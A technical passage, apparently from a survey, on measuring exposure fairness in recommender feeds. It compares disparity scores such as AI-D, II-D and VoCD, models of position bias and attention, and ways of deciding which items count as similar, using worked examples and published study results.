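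AI-D is 0.102 for the A-first feed and 0.073 for the A-second feed. Lower is fairer, so the A-second feed is fairer by AI-D, although the A-first feed is fairer by the Gini index with the same geometric weights. AI-D is the variance of exposure, because the random level equals the average exposure across items. It squares each item's difference from that average, so A's large lead in the A-first feed dominates the score. The A-first feed would be fairer by AI-D only if γ were above about 0.91.

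The measures disagree in a similar way on Lastfm, where BPR scores slightly fairer than NGCF on both versions of the Gini index but slightly less fair on AI-D and the Jain index. AI-D scores are also hard to interpret on their own because they shrink as the catalogue grows. On Lastfm, they range from 0.000668 for the most-popular recommender to 0.000019 for MultiVAE. Both scores look close to perfect fairness, even though the most-popular recommender displayed only about 1% of the catalogue. Rampisela and colleagues warn that rounding can erase the differences between systems.

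II-D, or individual-user-to-individual-item disparity, makes the comparison separately for each user before averaging:

II-D = average over all user–item pairs of (item's exposure to that user − random exposure)².

When each user receives only one list, this score is the same for every recommender. In the five-item example, every user has one item with an exposure of 1, one with 0.8 and three with 0. The differences from 0.36 are 0.64, 0.44 and, for the other three items, −0.36, whichever items fill the slots. II-D is therefore 0.198 for the original feed, the A-first feed, the A-second feed and a feed that shows everyone the same two items. In the 2023 review, all seven recommenders scored 0.000970 on Lastfm and 0.000828 on MovieLens.

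The score can vary once users receive several lists. If u1 saw A and C in one round and B and E in the next, the average exposure to u1 would be 0.5 for A and B, 0.4 for C and E, and 0 for D. u1's contribution to II-D would fall from 0.198 to 0.034. Wu and colleagues designed their framework for systems that draw rankings at random from a distribution, where this kind of variation is expected. Even there, a low II-D means each user sees something close to a random selection. A system that always shows people their own favourites can do well on AI-D if those favourites are spread evenly over the catalogue, and still do badly on II-D.

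### What rank misses in real feeds

Most of the standard functions come from research on web search, where people often leave once they have found an answer. Jeunen (2023), in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*, argues that these functions suit social media poorly because users don't usually leave a feed after liking a post. In Jeunen's model, each user arrives with a "scrolling budget", and the probability of seeing position r is the probability that the budget reaches that far. A single parameter, ρ, sets how quickly this probability falls with rank. If ρ is 1, the probability is exactly 1/rank, so 10% of users see the tenth post. If ρ is 0.5, 28% see it, and if ρ is 2, only 2% do.

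Jeunen tested the curves on one million sessions from a social media platform's short-video feed, collected over five days in February 2023. The platform had varied the ranks of posts experimentally. Each post took up most of the phone screen, so Jeunen could tell from the logs which posts each user had reached. Jeunen fitted the curves to 80% of the data and tested their predictions of views on the rest. Over the first five positions, the standard logarithmic curve gave the actual outcome (viewed or not) a geometric mean probability of about 58%. The fitted logarithmic, geometric and scrolling-budget curves all reached about 60%.

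Over the first 100 positions, the scrolling-budget curve did better than the other formulas, at 71% compared with 69% for both the standard logarithmic curve and the fitted geometric one. Adding the user's past scrolling depth and the usual depth at that time of day raised the scrolling-budget curve to 62% over the first five positions and 72% over 100. At the top of the feed, adding these two inputs helped about as much as replacing the standard curve.

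Jeunen found that the standard logarithmic curve falls too slowly for this feed, so a fairness score based on it gives lower positions too much weight. The evidence that better curves also predict business results is weaker. In a live test, offline estimates using the scrolling-budget curve correlated 16% more strongly with actual engagement than estimates using the standard curve, but the correlation was based on only five daily averages.

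A platform that can log which posts reached the screen has less need for a position-based examination function. Twitter's impression counts, for example, already leave out posts that the user never scrolled to. Applying an examination function to these counts would penalise low-ranked posts twice for the same lack of scrolling. Such functions are more useful when the data record only which posts the system placed in a list.

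Items in a grid or a carousel (a row that users swipe sideways) have no single order from top to bottom. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) summarises eye-tracking research showing that people's gaze tends to follow an F shape in regular grids but favours the middle in irregular ones, such as image search results. Only one eye-tracking dataset, RecGaze, covers carousels. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) concludes that established assumptions from web search fail in carousels, so position weights taken from search pages have little support there.

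*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) estimated attention on the grid used by Viator, a travel booking site. The top-left cell was the most likely to be seen. In the second row, the fourth cell was about 10% more likely to be seen than the third, possibly because people notice the edge of the screen more. In the third row, which most users see only after scrolling, there was almost no difference between left and right. A formula that gives each cell less weight than the one to its left would therefore misestimate attention in both rows. These estimates depend on a language model's ratings of each item's relevance, and the study had not yet confirmed their value in a live experiment.

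Time on screen could replace position weights as a measure of attention, but it favours some formats. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) reports that Instagram's predictions of time spent partly reflect a video's length. Instagram therefore also predicts whether a viewer will spend longer on a post than the 75th percentile of time spent on posts of similar size. It compares videos by duration, multi-image posts by the number of images, and photos by the number of words in them. For videos, this reduced the correlation with length from 0.22 to −0.02.

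In a related change, Instagram's ranking gave a post extra credit when its predicted time exceeded the post's own average time per view. After the change, total displays rose by 0.67%, and photos, multi-image posts and shorter content moved up in the ranking. Chen and colleagues later ran a live experiment comparing several versions of the ranking with one that left out this use of predicted time, measuring the differences over seven days. Adding plain predicted time raised total time spent by 0.20% and lowered displays by 0.10%. Adding only the term adjusted for a post's average also raised time spent by 0.20%, but raised displays by 0.77%.

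The same change to a feed can therefore produce different results depending on whether exposure is measured in seconds or displays. If exposure is measured in seconds, a long video counts as better treated than a photo displayed just as often. The Instagram experiment measured totals, so it does not establish whether the additional displays were spread more evenly among posts.

### Displays that reach interested users

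Position weights don't account for whether the user is interested in the item. Suppose only u3 and u4 care about the event in the five-item feed, u1 and u2 care about C's subject, and nobody who saw D was interested in it. Counting only displays to interested users, with logarithmic weights, reduces A's exposure from 3.63 to 1.63. B stays at 1.00 and C at 1.26, while D falls to 0. Much of A's apparent advantage over B came from displays to uninterested users.

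Each position weight can be multiplied by an estimate of the item's relevance to the user, as some impact-based fairness scores do. The estimate often has to come from the platform's own predictions, which reflect more than the user's interest in the item. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking posts, so much of the prediction reflects how readily that person likes posts in general.

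Weighting displays by the predicted chance of a like can distort a comparison between items. Suppose the feed shows post B to someone who likes 20% of all posts and has a predicted 22% chance of liking B. It shows post D to someone who likes 1% of posts and has a predicted 5% chance of liking D. B's display then gets more than four times the weight of D's. But D's display is better matched relative to each person's usual rate, because the prediction for D is four percentage points above that rate and the prediction for B is only two points above it.

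Chen and colleagues argue for keeping both quantities when ranking posts, because a like from someone who habitually likes posts is still a real like. In live tests of six such adjustments, using both quantities did better than using either alone on 11 of 13 outcomes, though not every difference was statistically significant. The outcomes mostly measured engagement, such as sessions and time spent. A fairness auditor would still have to decide which quantity better represents the benefit to a provider.

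### Exposure and provider income

Even equally prominent displays to equally interested users can bring providers different returns. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, argue that fairness research wrongly treats a provider's benefit as proportional to exposure. They use "income" broadly for measurable gains such as revenue or orders, and calculate it as:

income = sum over rankings of (exposure × income per unit of exposure at that moment).

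The income from each unit of exposure can change with time, place or market conditions. Suppose two equally relevant restaurants each get ten units of exposure, and a unit is worth 1.0 at lunchtime and 0.2 in mid-afternoon. If the first gets eight units at lunchtime and two in the afternoon, it earns 8.4. If the second gets two at lunchtime and eight in the afternoon, it earns 3.6. The first restaurant earns more than twice as much as the second, even though their exposure is equal.

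Li and colleagues give breaking news as another example, where early exposure is worth more than late exposure. Two reports of the same event could have equal exposure totals at the end of the day even though one appeared in the first hour and the other in the evening. Li and colleagues require each item's accumulated income to be proportional to its relevance, so equally relevant items should accumulate the same income.

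In tests on public ranking datasets with simulated income, a ranking method designed for this standard produced fairer incomes than existing exposure-based methods and kept relevance competitive. The simulated income was calibrated with advertising and e-commerce logs, but the simulation assumed that the value of exposure varies over time, so it can't show how far real providers' incomes depart from their exposure. Applying the standard to a live feed would also require data on sales or other results, which outside auditors rarely have. A ranking system controls exposure directly and income only indirectly, which is a reason to keep measuring exposure even where income matters more to the provider.

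Exposure can also be a burden. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) shows this for people whom automated agents contact on behalf of other users. In its model, based on a survey of 2,499 dating-platform users, contacting women and men at equal rates left women with up to 1.7 times as much unwanted contact as men.

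## Deciding which items count as similar

Whether an exposure gap between two items is unfair depends on whether the items are similar, which can't be determined from exposure figures. Wang and Wang let whoever applies their (α, β)-fairness choose how to measure the distance between items. The measure could compare the items' content, their labels, the people who clicked them or the opinions of human judges. In the five-item feed, comparing subjects pairs A with B and E, the other reports of the same event. Comparing audiences pairs A with C instead, so the gap of four displays between A and E is no longer counted.

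### Identical content and shared labels

Counting only identical items as similar requires the least judgement. A program compares two texts or image files and sets the distance to 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Subject and quality can't explain a gap in exposure between two identical posts, so these pairs suit experiments on live feeds. But ordinary feeds contain few identical pairs, and a changed comma or a cropped picture moves the distance from 0 to 1. Three different newsrooms wrote A, B and E, so under this rule they would be as far from each other as from C.

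Labels such as genres or product categories allow looser matches. In *FaiRIR*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) studied the "related items" that shops and video sites recommend beside an item. They measured the similarity of two films as the share of the first film's genres that the second also has. IMDb lists *Avatar* as action, adventure and fantasy, and *Gladiator* as action, adventure and drama, so the similarity is 2/3. The Jaccard index, a common alternative, divides the number of shared genres by the number that either film has, which gives 2/4. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives distances of 0.33 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the films count as similar under the *FaiRIR* measure but not under the Jaccard index.

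Comparing items by their labels is attractive for a public standard because anyone can check the comparison. It works badly when different labels mean nearly the same thing. *Metadata Embeddings for User and Item Cold-start Recommendations* (2015) gives the example of sunglasses labelled "aviators" and "wayfarers", which the same shoppers look at even though no product has both labels. A method that learns only from which labels occur together misses this similarity. Labels can also be too broad, since "politics" covers both a budget analysis and a campaign joke. Providers who write their own labels can choose ones that get their items compared favourably.

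### Cosine distance between embeddings

Embeddings avoid the need for matching labels. A language model can produce one from a post's text, and an image model can produce one from a picture. The usual way to compare two embeddings, x and y, is the cosine distance:

cosine distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| × |y|).

The dot product x · y is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching places. The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose A's embedding is (3, 4) and B's is (4, 3). Then x · y is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. If C's embedding is (5, 0), its cosine with A is 15/25 = 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. With α at 0.1, A and B count as similar, but A and C do not. The distance depends only on the directions of the embeddings, so if B's embedding were (8, 6), its distance from A would still be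 0.04.

Real embeddings are much longer (Dash and colleagues used 128 numbers per item), and their distances have no natural unit. With an α of 0.1, only near-copies may count as similar in one embedding, while half the catalogue may count in another. An auditor therefore has to examine some pairs of items on either side of the threshold before trusting it.

Embeddings made from content suit new items because they need no click history. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (Truong, Trenkle and colleagues, 2026) describes their use at Tubi, a streaming service. Embeddings made from descriptions and scripts rated most pairs of titles as moderately similar, and these ratings reflected closeness in meaning but not whether the same people would watch both. After Tubi switched to embeddings also trained to predict viewing, it promoted new titles 13% faster, and total viewing time rose by 0.10%.

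Content embeddings can miss audience taste, but this matters less in a fairness measure than in a recommender. Two documentaries on the same subject may have an equal claim to be shown even if one later proves more popular. A more serious fault is that content embeddings can overlook differences that ought to matter. For example, an accurate report and a false one about the same event may use almost the same words and so get similar embeddings.

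### Similarity from shared audiences

Many recommenders treat two items as similar when the same people click them. The simplest version gives each item a list with a 1 for every user who clicked it and a 0 for every user who didn't. Suppose the four users of the five-item feed click everything they see:

| Item | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
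| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Under this formula, A is more similar to C, which covers a different subject, than to B, which covers the same event as A. E's similarity to every other item is undefined because the formula divides by the length of E's list, which is 0. Users clicked every item they saw, so the differences in the table come entirely from what the system displayed.

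The cosine similarity between two items' clicks can never exceed the square root of the ratio of the smaller audience to the larger, because the items cannot share more users than the less popular one has. If one item has four times as many clicks as another, their cosine is at most 0.5. If it has a hundred times as many, the cosine is at most 0.1. An auditor who requires a cosine of 0.7 will therefore never compare two items whose audiences differ by much more than a factor of two. To the extent that items shown more often get more clicks, this threshold excludes the pairs with the largest exposure gaps.

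Differences between users distort audience overlap too. Favier, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?*, imagine a streaming service with 100 equally popular films. Half the users watch any given film with probability 0.01 and the other half with probability 0.20, and nobody has a taste for particular combinations. Any two films still share 1.82 times as many viewers as chance would predict, because someone who has watched one film is more likely to be a heavy viewer. This ratio is called lift:

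lift = (share of users who watched both) / (share who watched the first × share who watched the second).

Favier and colleagues built a model that uses only how popular each film is and how much each user watches. On the MovieLens-1M film ratings, it removed 81% of the systematic error made by a model that treats films as unrelated. On Amazon book reviews it removed 50%, and on Last.fm, where each user's list stops at 50 artists, it removed none.

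Cosine equals lift multiplied by the square root of the product of the two items' shares of users, so it tends to be highest among popular items, while lift tends to be highest among rare ones. *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (2026) also finds that cosine favours popular items, and that dividing by only one item's popularity removes the bias on one side but strengthens it on the other. In the table, all of B's users clicked A but only a quarter of A's users clicked B, so dividing by B's user count gives 1 and dividing by A's gives 0.25.

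Audience overlap still contains information about taste. In the MovieLens data, the rank correlation between the model's predicted lift and the actual lift was only 0.31, so activity and popularity set the general level of overlap but explained little about which pairs had unusually high overlap. A single threshold for the whole catalogue is a problem for a fairness measure because it mostly selects pairs of popular items under cosine similarity and pairs of rare items under lift.

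Two items can also share customers because people use them together, rather than because one could replace the other. Dash and colleagues give the example of a smartphone and its cover, which people often buy together. A phone maker has little reason to complain if covers get more exposure than its phone, but may well complain if a rival phone does.

### Popularity inside the recommender's own embeddings

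Most modern recommenders compress their click logs into embeddings, and a researcher who has trained a recommender can reuse them to measure similarity without further training. As with raw audience overlap, though, an item that few users saw collects few clicks, so its embedding may end up far from those of similar items. If the distance exceeds α, the measure leaves out the exposure gap between the items, even though that gap helped to create the distance.

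*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that this can happen. It studies Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), a common training method that adjusts embeddings so that items a user clicked score higher than items they didn't. Each click pulls the item's embedding towards that user's. A popular item has a large and varied audience, so the combined pull is strong and points towards the average user. A niche item gets fewer and weaker pulls, towards the tastes of a small group.

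Liu and colleagues found a "popularity direction" by subtracting the average embedding of the least popular items from that of the most popular ones. When LightGCN, a widely used recommender, was trained on MovieLens-1M, items' positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with their popularity.

This could change which items a fairness measure compares. In an invented example, the first number in an embedding stands for popularity and the second for subject matter. Two reports of the same event, one widely shown and one rarely shown, have the embeddings (3, 1) and (0.5, 1), so their cosine distance is 0.29. A widely shown item with the opposite subject matter, (3, −1), is 0.20 from the widely shown report. If α is 0.25, the measure compares the two unrelated popular items but not the two reports of the same event.

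The correlation of 0.99 does not prove that cosine distances behave this way. An item can lie further along the popularity direction just because its embedding is longer, and cosine distance ignores length. *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) found that length rises with popularity. It also found that the cosine between a user and an item mostly separated the items the user liked from the rest, whether or not they were popular. The exception was BPR, under which popular items had a high cosine even with users who had no interest in them.

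Other results give some support to this worry. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) found that the average cosine between users and items generally rose with the item's popularity. *Invariant Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift* (2023) trained small recommenders with three-dimensional embeddings and found preference and popularity entangled under both BPR and the main alternative, a softmax loss. A fairness measure needs distances between items, but the first result compares users with items, and the second concerns how an item's preference and popularity representations relate to each other. Truong and colleagues did compare items, and report that titles without a viewing history had low similarity to the rest of the catalogue in embeddings trained on viewing.

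The worry is therefore well founded for new items and for embeddings trained with BPR, but less certain for other training methods. *Item2Vec* (2016), which reduces the weight of popular items during training, produced better item representations than an older method, with a larger advantage for unpopular items. A direct test would measure the distance between the embeddings of items that have the same content but different exposure, such as duplicate listings.

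Methods that reduce popularity bias in recommendations do not necessarily fix these distances. The correction by Liu and colleagues cut the average popularity of LightGCN's recommendations on Tmall shopping data by 39%, but it adjusts only the users' embeddings, not the items'. An auditor could instead subtract the popularity component from each item's embedding. In the invented example, both reports then become (0, 1), at distance 0 from each other, and the unrelated item is as far away as possible. This might also remove some real differences in taste if people who like popular things tend to like similar things.

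Tubi's newer embeddings suggest another solution. The company trained them to predict viewing, but the program that produces a title's embedding uses only the title's own features, such as its genre, cast and script. Two titles with identical features get identical embeddings, even if the service has rarely shown one of them. But Tubi's features include vote counts and box-office figures, which partly reflect past popularity, so an auditor would have to leave those out.

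### Learning a distance from human judgements

People can judge similarity without clicks or labels, but few can say that two posts are exactly 0.17 apart. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) describes how to build a distance mostly from easier questions. A "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field, says whether item a is more like b or more like c. These answers are enough to sort all the items by their distance from one reference item. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for only a few places in the sorted list, and the method fills in the rest. Sorting 1,000 posts takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons for each reference item, but the number of numerical questions grows much more slowly as posts are added.

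The method then estimates the distance between any two items as the difference between their distances from the reference. Suppose the reference is A, and the arbiter puts B at 0.10 from A, E at 0.15, C at 0.70 and D at 0.75. The method estimates that B and E are 0.05 apart, and that C and D are too, although C and D may have nothing in common. Apart from rounding, the estimate can be too small but never too large. Underestimates are safe for the Lipschitz condition, because a smaller distance only makes the rule stricter. For a measure with a threshold, however, they create false pairs, and the feed would be penalized for treating C and D differently. Ilvento addresses this by adding more reference items and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. With C as a second reference, the arbiter would judge the distance between C and D directly.

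A feed constantly receives new posts, so no arbiter could compare them all. Ilvento shows how to extend the distance to unseen items, assuming a program can learn to tell whether an item lies within a given distance of a reference. If the arbiters agree but the program can't learn their judgements, Ilvento suggests that the decision may need continued human oversight.

Later researchers worked with real data. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgements about predictions of reoffending and tested several algorithms for learning a distance from them. It also describes how Lahoti and colleagues and Jung and colleagues avoided learning a distance by using people's judgements about pairs directly as constraints when training a model. This approach suits a company training its own ranking, but an auditor who wants to compare thousands of pairs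 that people haven't judged still needs a distance. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) proposed two more methods for learning a distance and described the literature on the problem as scarce.

Ilvento's main results assume one arbiter or full agreement among several, which Ilvento does not expect to hold in practice. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smaller of the proposed distances. Large disagreements call for discussion, because they may come from different expertise, errors or a real lack of consensus in society. Ilvento would worry about a system in which no disagreement ever arose.

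There is little evidence on how far people agree about feed items. For each of about 1,550 pairs of films, Dash and colleagues asked at least ten crowdworkers how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to recommend the second film to a friend who liked the first. One standard method's recommendations averaged 3.73. An average doesn't measure agreement, since ten answers of 3 and an even split between 1 and 5 have the same average. The question was also about good recommendations, and someone might recommend a film without thinking that it deserves equal exposure.

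Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* that there is no single ground truth for what makes two users similar, and they calculated their measure with two similarity formulas. Using more than one definition of similarity also makes sense for items, because a finding that holds under both a content distance and a sample of human judgements is much harder to dismiss than one that depends on a single embedding.

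### Differences that justify unequal exposure

Two items can be alike in subject and still differ in ways that many people would accept as reasons for unequal exposure. Dash and colleagues focused on differences in quality, which they measured by average customer rating. They simulated a shopper who follows a recommended link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random item, and they used each item's share of visits as its exposure. Among Amazon phones and accessories, a quarter of the items got 75% of the exposure. Quality did not explain this, since only 6–7% of the items had exposure in line with their ratings. One wireless charger rated 1.2 out of 5 got ten times the exposure its rating would justify.

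Dash and colleagues then defined how much exposure each item ought to get. In the formula below, w is the part of all exposure that every item shares equally, and the rest follows quality:

desired share = w / (number of items) + (1 − w) × (item's rating / sum of all ratings).

They also lowered the similarity score for items with different desired shares by multiplying the cosine by e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two shares. In a catalogue of five items, desired shares of 0.4 and 0.1 would reduce a cosine of 0.96 to 0.71. If w is 1, every item has the same desired share, so the score equals the cosine.

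Using the new score to choose related films made only a modest difference. For one standard recommender on MovieLens, the share of films within 20% of their desired exposure rose from 11% to 15%. Directly controlling how many times the system recommended each film raised the share to 99%. The crowdworkers' average rating fell from 3.73 to 3.63 with the new score and to 3.62 with direct control, but neither drop was statistically significant.

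A fairness measure can include quality in the distance between items or in each item's desired share of exposure. Suppose two reports of the same event have ratings of 4.8 and 2.4. If the rating is part of the distance, the reports may no longer count as similar, and the measure then sets no limit on the gap in their exposure, even if the feed shows the worse report ten times as often. If the rating sets the desired share and w is 0, the better report should get twice the exposure of the other, and the measure can detect when it gets more or less than that. The second approach seems preferable whenever people agree which item is better.

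Freshness and price affect what users want. An hour-old report of an election result may be useful when yesterday's is not, and a shopper choosing between identical headphones will normally want the cheaper pair. An auditor can allow for both by comparing only items of similar age or price. But if the range is too narrow, such as posts from the same minute, the audit may find hardly any pairs to compare.

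An author's reputation is a harder case. A record of accurate reporting is a reason to trust the author's next report. Follower numbers and past likes are weaker reasons because they depend partly on how often the platform showed the author's earlier work. Treating them as a relevant difference between items would let past inequality in exposure justify more of it, as click-trained embeddings can. Average ratings are less affected by this problem. Dash and colleagues argue that even if a recommendation leads a customer to an item, the rating still reflects what the customer thought of it.

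Whether a difference between items matters can be a policy decision. Dash and colleagues mention that YouTube, after criticism that its "Up next" list led viewers to extremist content, began recommending Fox News videos beside far-right conspiracy videos instead of more videos from the same channels. A content embedding might place the old and new recommendations close together, but YouTube had decided that they did not deserve the same exposure. A fairness audit has to take a position on such decisions, so it should state which differences it treats as relevant.

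### Copies and the unit of comparison

If every item has an equal claim to exposure, a provider can gain by uploading the same item again. Suppose ten providers have one item each and share 1,000 displays equally, so each gets 100. If one provider uploads ten clones of its item, the 20 items get 50 displays each. That provider now gets 550 displays and each of the others gets 50, so its share rises from 10% to 55%. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, ten clones would multiply a single-item provider's share by almost eleven.

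*FaiRIR* sets desired shares for individual items, so it would have the same weakness. Each clone would receive its own equal portion and, if customers gave it the same rating, its own portion for quality. Comparing only similar items does not help either. The clones are at distance 0 from the original, so each must receive about as much exposure as the original to meet the standard, and a platform that sensibly hid the duplicates would look unfair.

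The alternatives are to give an equal share to each cluster of near-identical items or to each provider. They can be compared using four providers. P uploads one video ten times. Q has one video that is nearly identical to P's. R has ten different videos, and S has one video unlike any of the others. The table gives each provider's percentage of total exposure:

| Equal share for each | P (ten copies) | Q (one near-copy) | R (ten different) | S (one different) |
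|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 45.5 | 4.5 | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| Cluster, split by item | 7.6 | 0.8 | 83.3 | 8.3 |
| Provider | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Distinct work by each provider | 7.7 | 7.7 | 76.9 | 7.7 |

Counting by item rewards P's ten uploads of one video as much as R's ten original videos. Counting by cluster removes the overall gain from copying but gives P ten-elevenths of the cluster's exposure, even though Q may have made the video first. Counting by provider gives P and Q equal shares and removes any gain from copying, but R gets no more for ten videos than S gets for one. The method in the last row merges copies only when they come from the same provider, so P's ten uploads count as one work, Q keeps a separate claim, and R gets credit for each video. For most feeds this looks like the best of the four, although it lets anyone who reposts another provider's video claim a full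 share.

Merging copies also requires deciding what counts as a copy, and a distance threshold can produce the wrong groups. Suppose a provider edits a clip twice, and each edit turns its embedding by 30 degrees in the same direction. The cosine distance is 0.13 between consecutive versions and 0.5 between the first and last. If copies are items within 0.2 of each other, the second version matches both the first and the third, but those two do not match each other. A program that links every matching pair puts all three in one cluster, and a long enough chain could join videos with nothing in common. Requiring every pair in a cluster to match prevents this, but then a provider can avoid having clones merged by editing each one a little more.

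Both provider-based rules depend on knowing who the providers are. If P opens ten accounts and uploads the video once from each, the system counts ten providers with one work each, and P again receives a multiplied share of exposure.

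## Comparing exposure within pairs of similar items

An auditor can check each pair of similar items for a gap in exposure, given display counts and a measure of the distance between items. Violation of Coverage Disparity (VoCD) measures how far a feed departs from Wang and Wang's (α, β)-fairness. It is the only measure in the 2023 review by Rampisela and colleagues that uses item similarity.

### From the rule to a score

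The calculation starts by finding every pair of items within distance α. For each pair, it computes the coverage disparity, which is the difference between the two display counts divided by the larger count:

CD(i, j) = |xᵢ − xⱼ| / max(xᵢ, xⱼ).

It then subtracts the tolerance β, sets any negative result to 0, and averages over the similar pairs:

VoCD = (1 / number of similar pairs) × Σ max(CD(i, j) − β, 0).

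A score of 0 means that no similar pair exceeds the tolerance, and higher scores are less fair.

In the five-item feed, A has four displays and B has one, so their coverage disparity is 3/4, or 0.75. Subtracting β, which is 0.2, leaves an excess of 0.55. E reports the same event, but the system never recommended it to anyone, and the formula in the 2023 review compares only recommended items. A and B are therefore the only similar pair, and VoCD is 0.55.

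In the rearranged feed, C reaches all four users. Of the three event reports, A is displayed twice, and B and E once each. A's exposure exceeds that of B and of E by 0.3 more than the tolerance, while B and E have equal exposure, so VoCD is 0.20. The Gini index and the other four count-based measures gave these two feeds identical scores.

Rampisela and colleagues proved that VoCD cannot exceed (m − 1)/m − β, where m is the number of users. With four users and β at 0.2, the limit is 0.55, so the original feed has the worst possible score. Whether VoCD can reach this limit depends on which items are similar. In one of their examples, three items appear 3, 2 and 1 times across three users' lists. With β at 0, VoCD reaches its limit of 2/3 if only the first and third items are similar, but is 1/3 if only the first and second are.

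Because of this, no general formula can rescale VoCD between its worst and best achievable values, although the review did rescale the Gini and Jain indices this way. Rampisela and colleagues left VoCD out of their October 2026 study because they kept only fairness measures that allow this correction.

### Items that nobody saw

The formula omits E, the worst-treated item in the original feed. Including E adds two pairs, A–E and B–E. Each has a coverage disparity of 1 and an excess of 0.8, which raises the average to 0.72.

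The original rule may not have this fault. The formula that Rampisela and colleagues give explicitly covers only recommended items. In their abstract, Wang and Wang call for similar coverage (similar numbers of displays) among "similar items", without limiting this to items that were displayed.

Comparing only displayed items can improve a system's score when it stops showing an item. Suppose the system gives B's only slot, at the top of u4's list, to C. A is now the only event report on display, so there are no similar pairs to average. A program that returns 0 in this case would report perfect fairness even though B is no longer shown to anyone.

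Adding the unseen items back is not enough to solve the problem. After the change, A exceeds the tolerance by 0.8 against both B and E. B and E have no displays, so their coverage disparity is 0/0 and the auditor has to choose a value. If equal neglect counts as no violation, the average is 0.53, which is better than the 0.72 before B lost its display. This happens because the ratio equals 1 whenever exactly one of the two items has no displays, so B, with its single display, was as far from E as A was.

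A better rule skips only the pairs in which neither item was displayed. Under this rule, the average rises from 0.72 to 0.80 when B disappears.

### A test that treated every item as similar

Rampisela and colleagues calculated VoCD with α = 2 and β = 0 for the seven recommenders in their 2023 comparison. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so every pair of displayed items counted as similar. They chose these settings to keep VoCD comparable with measures that ignore similarity and to avoid relying on embeddings. The test therefore didn't distinguish similar items from dissimilar ones, which is the feature that sets VoCD apart from the other measures, and there is still little evidence of how VoCD behaves with a realistic α.

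The test is still informative about the other parts of the formula. On Lastfm, the most-popular recommender had a VoCD of 0.67, which counts as fairer than SLIM's 0.70. SLIM is an older method that predicts interest from a weighted combination of the items a user has already chosen. It displayed 411 of the 2,823 items, or 15%, while the most-popular recommender displayed only 27, or under 1%. VoCD compared those 27 items with one another, which covers 351 of the almost four million pairs in the catalogue.

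The published coverage and VoCD scores are enough to work out what other choices of pairs would have given:

| Pairs included in the average | Most popular | SLIM | MultiVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items displayed (the published score) | 0.669 | 0.704 | 0.599 |
| At least one item displayed | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.792 |
| All pairs, with unseen pairs counted as equal | 0.019 | 0.264 | 0.712 |

Including all pairs makes the most-popular recommender look almost perfectly fair, because most pairs consist of two items that nobody saw. Including only pairs with at least one displayed item ranks the three recommenders in the same order as the Gini index, although the first two scores are close.

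The published formula does not always favour a popularity list. On MovieLens, the most-popular recommender had the worst VoCD of the seven, at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for SLIM. But on Lastfm, VoCD and the Gini index order only 16 of the 21 pairs of recommenders the same way, which is weaker agreement than between any two of the measures based on counts alone.

### Representations and thresholds

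With a realistic α, the same lists can get different scores depending on how the auditor represents the items. If the auditor compares the five items by subject, A and B are the only similar pair on display, and the VoCD is 0.55. Comparing them by audience might pair only A with C, which have four and two displays, and the score would be 0.30. If a third representation, perhaps based on tone, made only B and D similar, the score would be 0 because each has one display.

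Rampisela and colleagues found no way to remove this dependence on how items are represented, because computing the measure requires knowing which items are similar. This makes recommenders difficult to compare. Each usually trains its own embeddings, so two systems could show users the same lists and receive different scores. Using one outside representation for every system, such as a shared set of tags, avoids this problem, but a different set of tags could still change the results.

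The choice of α matters even when the representation is fixed. The embeddings used earlier to illustrate cosine distance put A and B 0.04 apart, B and C 0.20 apart, and A and C 0.40 apart. Suppose D is far from all three. With β at 0.2, the published formula gives:

| α | Similar pairs on display | VoCD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A–B | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | A–B, B–C | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | A–B, B–C, A–C | 0.38 |

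Here, a larger α improves the score because the additional pairs have smaller violations, which lower the average. This happens even though a larger α covers more pairs and so should make the standard harder to meet. An auditor who reports VoCD should therefore also report the number of pairs and the largest violation.

The threshold also makes the limit on coverage disparity end abruptly. The limit is the same for two identical items as for two items just within α of each other, but pairs just beyond α have no limit. Under the Lipschitz condition, the allowed difference grows steadily with distance.

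The tolerance β works well for items with many displays but poorly for items with few. A β of 0.2 permits counts of 50 and 40. For items with fewer than five displays, it permits no difference, because even counts of 4 and 3 have a disparity of 0.25. The event in the original feed fills five slots, which A, B and E can't share equally, so if all three appear, VoCD is at least 0.20. On Lastfm, where the average item had 6.6 displays, many comparisons would involve such small counts.

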